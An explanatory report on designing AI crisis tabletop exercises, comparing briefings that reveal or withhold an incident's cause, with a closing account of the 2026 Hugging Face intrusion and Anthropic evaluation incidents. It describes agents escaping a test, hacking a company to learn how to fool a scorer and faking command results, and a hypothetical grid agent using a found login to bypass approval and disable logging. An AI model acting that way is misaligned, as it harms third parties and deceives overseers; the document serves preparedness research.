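# Designing structured ambiguity into AI crisis exercise briefings

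## What is an AI crisis exercise, and what can its briefings leave open?

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency involving an artificial intelligence system, such as a cyberattack carried out by AI agents or a model that escapes its developer's control. Most are tabletop exercises, in which people take on roles such as minister, agency head or company security chief, hear about a fictional incident and discuss what they would do, without touching live computer systems. Hospitals, energy companies and police forces used this method to rehearse other emergencies long before anyone applied it to AI.

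Whoever writes the opening briefing has to decide what to tell the players about the cause of the crisis. The writer can tell them that criminals or the AI caused it, or can describe the damage without an agreed explanation, which is often all that real officials have at first.

### A two-hour exercise from start to finish

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series of AI exercises on a platform called Infinite Potential. The paper *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

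Ten to sixteen players take part without preparing beforehand. In the runs Smith and colleagues describe, they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which recommends a course of action to the president. The facilitator leads the discussion, controls its pace and plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. The role-play is light, so someone playing the treasury secretary, for example, speaks for that department's interests but need not imitate any real holder of the post. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology look much as they do now except where the scenario changes them.

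Turn one opens with the briefing. Players get intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and a subject-matter expert presents the situation and takes questions. The facilitator then leads them through their goals, their options and the possible consequences of each, until they have a recommendation for the president. Turn two is set later (a week later in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario). The expert returns with news that is usually worse, and the group works through the same steps again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first decisions. In some runs, they also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the arguments throughout, because RAND treats them as the product of the exercise.

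Other exercises give players information in smaller pieces called injects. An inject is a prepared message, such as an e-mail or a news article, that moves the story on and gives players something to react to. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and cybersecurity. Eight gave enough detail to show the format, and seven of those used a series of injects that players did not know beforehand. The exercises lasted from a few hours to a few days. Organisers often deliberately overload players with information to imitate the stress of an emergency, and hold a debriefing afterwards.

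Secure Community Network's *What to Expect Guide* (2024) distinguishes players from observers, who only watch, and evaluators, who judge whether the exercise met its objectives. Larger exercises add controllers. In the template that ShakeOut, an earthquake-drill programme, gives to organisers, controllers set the pace, give players key data and prompt them when play stalls, while simulators act the parts of absent organisations such as the press. The staff who release the injects and answer players' questions make up the control team. They know the ground truth, which is what the designers decided really happened in the scenario and why.

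Standard exercise documents already keep some information from players. CISA's *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook*, a template from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, contains scenario information that organisers must not give to players. State of Oregon's *TTX Facilitator Handbook Template* adds material for facilitators to the contents of the players' manual, and this material must not be shared outside the planning team. A designer who wants to withhold the cause of an incident can therefore record it in a handbook of this kind.

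### Who runs them, and for what

Governments began running AI exercises fairly recently. In June 2024, CISA's industry partnership held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia with more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described it as the first federal AI exercise. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full day of AI scenarios with CIGI, the think tank that produced *AI National Security Scenarios*. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European arm developed those sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute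 Mila.

Research institutes run the most sessions. Girven, who works on RAND's programme, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in roughly its first year. The programme has continued since then, and RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026.

There is less public information about exercises at AI companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) lists incident readiness exercises among the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at several companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined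 to comment. There is no public information on how any of these companies write their briefings.

Exercises differ more in purpose than in format. When clients request an exercise, Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the consultancy Booz Allen, always asks "Why?", according to Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*. One reason is training, the use that Vykopal and colleagues studied, in which players practise deciding and communicating under pressure. Another is testing a plan, as in the second exercise of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, where companies tried out a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. A third is research. RAND runs its sessions to learn which judgments officials struggle with and what they wish they had. The team behind Intelligence Rising, a game about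 competition between AI developers, has also used its games for research. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

How much a briefing should hold back depends on the exercise's purpose. Hiding the cause of the crisis matters a great deal if the organiser wants to see how officials decide before they know what they are dealing with, but it adds little if the organiser only wants to know whether the night-shift phone list works.

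### Three things "deliberate" can mean

When an AI system is involved in an incident, asking whether the incident was deliberate raises at least two questions: whether people intended it, and whether the system itself was working towards it. For an ordinary cyberattack, only the first question applies.

The harm may be deliberate in the sense that a person intended it and used the AI as a tool, or tampered with it. It may also be deliberate in the sense that the AI system pursued an aim its operators did not want, even though no person wanted the harm. The severe form of this is loss of control, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy towards objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Otherwise, the harm was not deliberate, and was caused by a fault, a wrong setting or a misunderstood instruction.

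A made-up incident shows how little the first hours may do to separate these. Suppose the players receive this report:

> At 02:10 an AI agent that Norland Power uses to schedule repairs began switching off substations. It shut down 14 in 11 minutes, and about 200,000 homes have no electricity. The commands carried a senior engineer's valid login. The agent's log for the previous hour is missing. Norland has disconnected the agent.

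Perhaps an intruder stole the engineer's login, planted an instruction in a repair ticket that the agent would read, and then wiped the log.

Another possibility is that there was no intruder. Norland had trained the agent to reduce the backlog of overdue repairs, and crews can only work on lines with the power off, so the agent began cutting power to lines. When an approval step blocked it, the agent found the engineer's login in a shared folder, used it to get past the step, and turned off the logging that would have alerted a supervisor.

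The engineer may instead have lent the agent the login for a test on a simulator, and an overnight software update may have switched the agent to the real grid and overwritten the log.

Every statement in the report is true in all three versions. The missing log looks suspicious in the first two but is only an inconvenience in the third. Real first reports can be just as incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face had contained an intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own model tests.

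An agent that pursues an unwanted aim can be hard to distinguish from one that malfunctions, since both do something their operators never asked for. *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of 1,725 risks that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, offers a workable way to separate them. They record who caused a harm (human, AI or other) separately from whether it was intentional, and they count a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Scenario writers can apply that definition to software without deciding whether software has a mind. The practical test it suggests is whether the agent would have looked for another route if something had blocked it. Norland's agent did so in the backlog version, while in the simulator version it sent routine commands to what its settings identified as a test system.

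Some causes don't fit into a single category. An intruder may exploit a wrong setting, or a careless instruction may set off a persistent agent. Slattery and colleagues classified the cause of 21% of the risks they coded as "other", because the source framework was ambiguous or because people and AI caused the harm together. Designers can write a mixed cause into the ground truth, but they should do it knowingly.

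Common categories blur these differences. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) sorts crisis scenarios into intended and unintended, which serves its aim of collecting a varied set but is too coarse for a briefing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, separates malicious use from malfunctions but counts both unreliability and possible loss of control as malfunctions. A minister who hears "malfunction" therefore still does not know whether the agent might work around the repair. When Britain's AI minister told The Indian Express in August 2026 that two models under test had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions", "deliberate" described the models' conduct, not any person's plan. A briefing that uses the word without saying whose intention it means will confuse its players.

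### Structured ambiguity and plain vagueness

Structured ambiguity is planned uncertainty. The designers know which explanations are open, what evidence bears on each, and when the players will see it. In the Norland case, they would write down before the players arrive which version is true (say, the simulator version), that the intruder and backlog versions must stay credible through turn one, and which facts will later count for or against each version.

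A vague scenario can look identical to a structured one on the page, but its designers have not decided what happened. Suppose a player asks, "Did the login come from inside the building?" The control team in a structured exercise has an answer, even if it is "investigators will not know until tomorrow", while the team in a vague one has to improvise. A careless reply may accidentally rule out two of the explanations, or contradict what another member of staff told a different player ten minutes earlier. In the debriefing, nobody can tell the players whether they read the evidence well if it was not designed to support any particular conclusions.

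Vykopal and colleagues summarise a proposal from researchers who want to leave more to the players. The researchers argue that real emergencies are uncertain and have no obvious solution, so exercises misrepresent them when designers simplify the problem in advance. They want players to bring unsolved problems themselves and make them manageable during the session. This is a fair criticism of exercises with one right answer, but designers can leave open what the problem is and how to solve it while still deciding in advance what caused the blackout.

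Organisers already differ on how much to disclose. In the European scenario that Shamir and colleagues describe, criminals exploit a government-backed AI model, so the debate starts from misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) exercise gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, and later added signs of foreign interference. This shows that organisers can build a session around an uncertain cause, but not that players learn more from one.

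### Missing, imprecise and conflicting evidence

A designer can make players unsure in different ways. Researchers who study how patients and forecasters handle uncertainty have classified these fairly carefully.

Evidence can be missing, like Norland's lost hour of logs. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia*, a study of memory clinics, calls this incompleteness, as when a doctor tells a patient that there is too little information yet to determine what is going on. Evidence can also be imprecise. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, a paper on climate projections, gives the example of a forecast of one to three inches of snow. In the blackout, an investigator might place the theft of the login "some time in the past two to nine days". Finally, evidence can conflict, as when one forecaster expects one inch and another expects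 three, or when Norland's engineers trace the login to the control room while an outside security firm traces it abroad.

*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* uses "ambiguity" only for a range or set of possible values and treats disagreement between sources as something else. *Cause or Effect?*, a study of cancer patients, uses the word more broadly, for missing, conflicting and imprecise evidence, and "structured ambiguity" follows that broader use. Whether imprecision and conflict are distinct kinds of uncertainty is an open question. Several experiments suggest that people treat them differently, but some mathematical treatments of probability do not require the distinction.

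The behavioural evidence matters more for exercise design. People generally dislike conflicting information more than imprecise information, but not in every setting. *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* recounts an experiment in which insurers saw risk estimates from two modelling firms. For catastrophic risks such as floods, the insurers tended to charge more when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on a wide range. For house fires, they tended to do the opposite. *Conflictive Uncertainty* explains that people who hear contradictory accounts wonder both what is true and which source to believe. Players who are missing information can wait or send someone to look, but when two confident experts disagree, they have to judge the experts, which is a different skill to rehearse.

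Four techniques put these kinds of uncertainty into a briefing. Staged evidence spreads clues over several injects, so an explanation that looked strong in turn one may weaken in turn two. With probability language, the briefing's writers tie words to fixed ranges, such as "likely" for 55–80%, and state separately how good the basis for the judgment is. Disagreeing experts draw different conclusions from the same facts and give the players their reasons. A red cell is a small group that argues for an explanation other than the leading one, which makes it harder for the players to settle on a culprit too early. The term here does not mean a team that plays the enemy.

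## What changes when players are told the cause?

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise comes closer than most to answering this question, because its players faced the same crisis twice, first without knowing who had caused it and then knowing. Smith and colleagues published the results of four runs in October 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has run two other sets of games in which some players knew more about their opponent than others did. These games are not a clean test, but they give a fair idea of what an organiser gains and loses by naming the cause in the briefing.

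### The Robot Insurgency exercise

The four runs took place over two months from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each and 50 in all. Seventeen of the 50 were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The number of players with government experience varied widely between groups, from only one in the third to everyone in the fourth.

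In turn one, players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power across the United States. Twenty-six people had died in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. The briefing left open who was responsible. In turn two, players heard that autonomous AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

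All four groups spent part of turn one debating who had done it, because each suspect called for a different response:

- **China.** Players said the attack would then be an act of war. They wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists.** This might call for a broad international coalition, and players would want China in it.
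- **A rogue AI agent.** Players wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

The United States could hardly do all of these at once. Smith and colleagues point out that it would be very difficult to mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for China's close help against an AI agent. Players also could not comfortably wait to learn the cause. They feared more attacks and said this uncertainty would push them towards aggressive and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

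So the groups also looked for no-regret actions, meaning responses worth taking whichever explanation turned out to be true. They found three: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and drawing up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These actions are largely defensive, and a government can begin them without accusing anyone. They can still do harm (a hospital may depend on the data centre that officials isolate), and players asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures. The government would also still have to decide what to say to Beijing, the choice that depended most on the culprit.

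Players in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. They asked for a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and a separate way to tell whether its attack was accidental or intentional. It makes sense to separate these capabilities, because an agent that had escaped from a Chinese laboratory would have a Chinese owner even though China had not ordered its attack.

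RAND left the cause open because it wanted to study both a large cyberattack that a state carries out with AI agents and a loss of control over the agents themselves. Smith and colleagues considered the two risks related because a rogue agent would act through computer networks, at least at first. An unattributed attack let them explore preparations for both, and they then chose to lean towards loss of control. They did not set out to measure how ambiguity affects players.

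### Why turn one and turn two are not a before-and-after test

Once players knew in turn two that AI agents were responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. All four also wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Comparing turn two with turn one may not isolate the effect of telling players the cause.

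But other things changed along with the cause. The crisis was worse in turn two, with the agents spread around the world and running factories, so a player who favored drastic weapons may have been reacting to the scale of the threat. Every group also took the turns in the same order, so by turn two the players had already argued through one round and might have changed their views even without learning anything about the culprit. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the four groups did not face quite the same problem. There was also no control group that knew the cause from the start or never learned it.

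The results are also limited because RAND's analysts drew themes from their notes and did not publish a count of which players favoured which response, so nobody can work out how many changed their minds after the reveal. The stronger evidence comes from turn one, when players said what they would do if China was responsible and what they would do if an AI was. This evidence doesn't require comparing the turns, but it relies on players being able to predict their own behaviour, which is a weaker basis than watching them act.

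Players in turn two knew that AI agents had attacked them but still did not know what the agents wanted, and the agents did not communicate. Players had to guess the agents' goals before recommending anything, and they asked to better understand what might motivate such a system. A designer can therefore disclose only part of the cause, for instance by confirming that an AI agent acted alone without revealing its aim.

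RAND has suggested that future runs may let players analyse and attribute the attack rapidly, which would come closer to a real comparison. If those groups behaved differently in turn one from the first four groups, attribution would be a plausible reason, although differences between the players could still explain the result.

### Three cyberattacks with different degrees of certainty

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games that CSIS ran to see how US policymakers would respond to a deadly cyberattack. As in RAND's exercise, senior experts played cabinet-level officials. Each game had a different suspected attacker, and US intelligence agencies were more certain in some games than in others. Before any discussion, players recorded their preferred responses on a worksheet, using scales from mild to severe. At the end, the researchers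 asked them whether the United States was at war.

| Suspected attacker | Confidence in the attribution | Deaths | Players who said "at war" | Average severity of cyber response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Very low | A few | 6 of 10 | 4 |
| China | Low | Tens | 9 of 11 | 5.5 |
| Iran | High | Thousands | 8 of 9 | 6 |

In the table, the response hardens as the attribution gets firmer, but the deaths rise in the same order, so either could be the reason. Iran is also much weaker militarily than the other two, and in the China game a blockade of Taiwan was under way, which took up most of the players' attention. Harding and colleagues say they could not separate these factors, and they propose 30 to 40 further games to do so.

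The players' discussions are more informative than the averages. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another suspected politically motivated hackers who might be based in Romania, and the National Security Agency had not reached a view. Some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly anyway. Others would not retaliate until the attribution was definite, partly because they doubted that allies would support them, and some wanted room to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. One participant complained that they wanted to impose costs but were "not sure who to impose costs against". Harding and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the attacker made responses slower and more tentative.

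The full text of CSIS's Russia scenario, in the appendix, narrates Russian military intelligence officers triggering the malware, and only afterwards lists the facts available to officials in the story, who are still uncertain about the attacker. If players read it in that form, they knew the answer and had to pretend they didn't. That is a different task from making a judgment while unsure, and some of the willingness to blame Russia may have come from having read the answer. A designer can avoid this problem by giving players only what their characters would know.

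The games also produced a result that seems to contradict RAND's. Players did not ask about the attacker's intent, and when the researchers raised it, most said it did not matter. In RAND's exercise, players wanted a capability for telling accident from intent. Most likely, the CSIS players assumed that some group of people had meant to attack. They had someone to punish or deter even without knowing how much harm the attackers had intended. When an AI agent may have acted by itself, whether there is an enemy at all depends on whether anyone intended the attack. Even in the Russia game, players who voted that the country was not at war had doubts about Russia's intent as well as its responsibility.

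### The randomised games

An earlier CSIS project assigned players at random to deal with the problem of too many things varying at once. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the results of two tabletop exercises that Jensen, Atalan and Macias ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. Players led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear rival, Purple State, over a small country allied to Green.

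The researchers split the players into two groups in separate rooms and gave them packets that differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its military and national security system. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it. The researchers fixed Purple's moves in advance, so both groups faced the same escalation over three rounds, from a diplomatic crisis to a limited missile strike on the ally and then to widespread conventional attacks that also hit Green.

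For most of the game, the missing information made no measurable difference. In round one, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were on average. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation in rounds two and three. But in round three, the players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose stronger conventional military responses. They argued that hitting harder would make up for their poorer intelligence and keep the crisis from growing, while the informed group preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

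That one difference is weak evidence. It was the only significant result among six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so their answers were not fully independent. Jensen and colleagues call for more observations and a wider range of players, and warn that age, gender and type of experience could have affected the results. For comparison, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) drew on 580 players for a wargame about uncertainty and new technology.

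For exercise designers, the more important difference between the two groups was what they knew about Purple, since both were sure it had fired the missiles. This may explain why uncertainty seems to have opposite effects in the two CSIS projects. Officials tend to hold back when they don't know whom to hit, but they may decide to hit hard while they can when they know who the opponent is but not how strong it is. RAND's players showed some of both effects, since doubt about the culprit divided them over whom to confront and doubt about the next attack made them more aggressive. Withholding the cause therefore won't necessarily make players more cautious in every respect.

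Survey researchers can vary attribution more easily, because they need only change a few lines of text. *Responding to uncertainty*, a survey experiment on public support for retaliation, argues that the covertness of an attack (how certain the attribution is and when it arrives) affects escalation more than either the type of attack or the damage it does. This supports varying the cause in an exercise, although survey respondents don't face the pressures that officials do in a meeting.

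### What a stated cause removes from the test

The main reason to withhold the cause is validity, which is whether a test measures what its users think it measures. In a real incident, officials have to form a view of what happened, decide how far to trust it, and decide what to do in the meantime. If the briefing gives them the cause, they skip all of that, and the exercise shows only what they do once they know.

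Suppose the briefing on the blackout that Norland Power's AI agent caused begins by explaining that an overnight software update had connected the agent to the real grid by mistake. The players would presumably reverse the update, restore power and call the supplier. The organiser would learn how quickly they can do this, but not whether they would have spent the first six hours looking for an intruder, or had the engineer arrested, if the briefing had not told them the cause.

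The difference matters most when someone turns the results into advice. The finding that "officials chose to cooperate with China" is about officials who knew an AI had acted alone. Smith and colleagues' players would have considered nearly the opposite response if they had believed China was responsible. A government could leave a well-run exercise with a good plan for rogue AI agents and still not know whether it would recognise when to use it.

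Players who are told the cause are also less likely to look for no-regret actions. RAND's players looked for them because they could not settle on a culprit. A group that has been told the culprit has little reason to ask which of its measures would still help if that diagnosis were wrong, so an organiser who wants a list of no-regret actions has to leave the cause open or ask for the list directly.

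If players are told who carried out a cyberattack, the exercise can't test how they decide whether to accuse a state when the evidence is disputed. In CSIS's Russia game, two firms disagreed and an intelligence agency needed more time, and the players had to decide whether to accuse a nuclear power anyway. Ministers would make that decision in a real crisis, even though investigators and intelligence agencies diagnose the attack and give them a judgment. That division of work is a good reason not to make a cabinet pore over server logs, but the exercise can leave out the forensics and still leave the cause uncertain.

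Withholding the cause does not guarantee a valid test, however. RAND runs Robot Insurgency as part of a series about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, so players have a reason to suspect an AI before they hear any evidence. They may guess the cause from the invitation and reason backwards from it, in which case the exercise tests how well they can guess the organiser's intentions. A neutral title helps, as does a series in which the AI is sometimes not the cause.

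### When to state the cause

Many good exercises tell players the cause, for sensible reasons. The Cipher Brief's *How to Run a Cyber War…Game* describes sessions at a security conference where teams had only 10 to 20 minutes to prepare advice for a mock president. The organisers wanted to test response options, but had found that the question of who was responsible easily distracted players. They therefore stipulated that intelligence agencies had high confidence in their findings, which kept the teams focused on the response. The organisers add that leaving the culprit uncertain is useful when the aim is to see how people react to that uncertainty.

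Another good reason to tell players the cause is to compare policies for a single threat. At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, took 14 senior leaders and experts through a fictional pandemic. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* that players began with an engineered virus and an ongoing investigation into its suspected deliberate release. In the second of three rounds, they learned that an extremist group had made the virus with the help of AI tools for biological design. In the final round, they discussed how to manage such risks in future. The organisers wanted ideas for safeguards on those tools, and a long argument over whether the virus had leaked from an ordinary laboratory would have used up the time. The resulting recommendations address only one route to catastrophe.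 The exercise could not show whether this route deserves more attention than others, because the organisers had already decided that when they wrote the scenario.

Players who know the cause still face hard questions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. The scenario centered on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with states and other groups racing to acquire similar weapons. Players had to decide questions that did not depend on who released the virus: whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress.

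The case for telling players the cause is strongest when the exercise is meant to rehearse a procedure. Smith and colleagues' players wanted to switch off the riskiest systems but did not know which ones those were, or whether the government could organise a shutdown at all. In an exercise on that problem, players should work out who has the authority, which companies have to act and what fails when they do. Uncertainty about the attacker would only distract them. The briefing still needs to be more specific than "malfunction", because a faulty agent may stay off once someone disconnects it, while an agent pursuing its own aim may have prepared another way in.

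Beginners who have never sat in a crisis meeting probably also benefit from being told the cause. They have to learn what each department does, who can order what, and how to reach a decision before time runs out. It seems reasonable to let them practise this on a crisis with a known cause before asking them to work out the cause as well. This suggestion is based on common sense, since none of these exercises tested that sequence.

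An organiser who wants to see both the diagnosis and the response can withhold the cause in the first turn and reveal it in the second, as RAND did. Each turn gets less time, and players who guessed wrong may feel tricked. But the organiser can watch the group commit itself before it knows the cause, which discussion after the reveal cannot reproduce.

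## How long does the cause of a real AI incident stay uncertain?

In the best-documented case so far, the public learned who was responsible five days after hearing of the incident, but waited nearly six weeks for a reliable account of the motive. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were OpenAI's, and had got out of a test without OpenAI intending it. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, and it found that its models had also attacked outside organisations. Anthropic published an explanation at the end of July and later withdrew an important part of it.

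### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. The agents being tested were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They ran without some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. They reached the internet from 8 July and took over parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

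Most of the dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the announcement in which OpenAI (2026) admitted its part, and OpenAI's technical report from August.

| Date in 2026 | What was known, and by whom | Leading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the intruder out. OpenAI does not know that its agents are involved. | An unidentified intruder |
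| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion. It does not know which model powered the agents or who ran them. | An attacker using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model without any |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | Unchanged |
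| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by ExploitGym agents inside its own network. It sees no link to Hugging Face. | Two separate incidents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies compare notes. The public does not know yet. | OpenAI's own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible. | The models wanted the solutions to the test |
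| 27–28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction. OpenAI adds that one of the models was an internal research prototype. | Unchanged |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, publish their investigation of the agents' behaviour. | The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer |

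On 16 July, an adviser could have told a minister that an AI agent system had taken many thousands of actions, that some internal datasets and credentials were compromised, that Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models, and that law enforcement had received a report. The adviser could not have said whether any person had wanted this to happen.

Both explanations that Hugging Face offered that day involved an attacker, but the actual cause was a developer that had lost control of its own test. A designer who wants to make an exercise this hard can leave the true cause off the players' first list of possible explanations.

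For the next four days, Hugging Face had traces of the intrusion and OpenAI had records of its agents, but neither had connected the two. The companies were in contact, but they were discussing whether OpenAI was a victim. They made the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology compiled from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, dates the first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. Small contradictions like this are normal, and a realistic briefing can contain a few.

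OpenAI also had an earlier warning on 27 June, when an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. By July, some people therefore already knew about the agents' earlier behaviour, but nobody had connected it to an attack on another company.

The timing fits the one-week gap between turns in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise fairly well, although five days may be unusually fast. OpenAI had kept the records, looked through them and admitted what it found. A hostile government or criminal group would probably do none of this for investigators.

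### The motive took five weeks longer

When OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, it said the models had been so focused on solving ExploitGym that they went to Hugging Face to get the solutions. News reports repeated this explanation, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. The agents discovered a way to communicate with one another, and within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They set out to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning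 how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had got its flag, so they could have just handed in their answers.

The difference matters to anyone managing the response, because agents that only want answers have little reason to continue once they have them, while agents that want to hide their cheating have a reason to falsify records. Some agents in this incident did falsify records, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked command results. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not be sure they had found them all. Investigators were therefore working out the motive from records that the agents had tried to alter.

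The new motive did not entirely replace the old one. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak ranked understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or other agents' work as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but adds that most agents already had the right flag. On 26 August, an adviser could have said firmly that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but would have had to hedge on whether they went to Hugging Face mainly for the scorer or for solutions.

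The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the removals they point out.

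The investigators also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to search them. It often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and the investigators cannot rule out that it misled them.

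Their findings changed as they got more data. On their first visit, on 30 and 31 July, they started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more. On the second, in early August, they found signs that these transcripts covered only a minority of the agents' activity, and OpenAI later put the share at roughly 30%. They discovered the faked commands, which an earlier search for deception had missed, only on the third visit, in mid-August, when they had data on over 90% of the activity. An honest report written in the first week of August would therefore have left out the faked commands, one of the most important facts about the case.

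*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's admission, while Willison called the same attack accidental. Both words can be right, since "accidental" describes OpenAI's intent and "rogue" describes the models' behavior.

A bigger change came as new evidence appeared. On 29 July, Forlini wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) that the models were just completing a task and might not have thought of it as cheating. A Hugging Face employee had said publicly that the agent only simulated its destructive cloud commands, which made it look cautious. Four weeks later, after outsiders had read the agents' recorded reasoning, Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described an elaborate cover-up. In that reasoning, many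 agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway.

### Misunderstanding or misconduct at Anthropic

Anthropic discovered the incidents before the victims did. The company began searching its test records on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so they were not looking for a cause. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light only in August.

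The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

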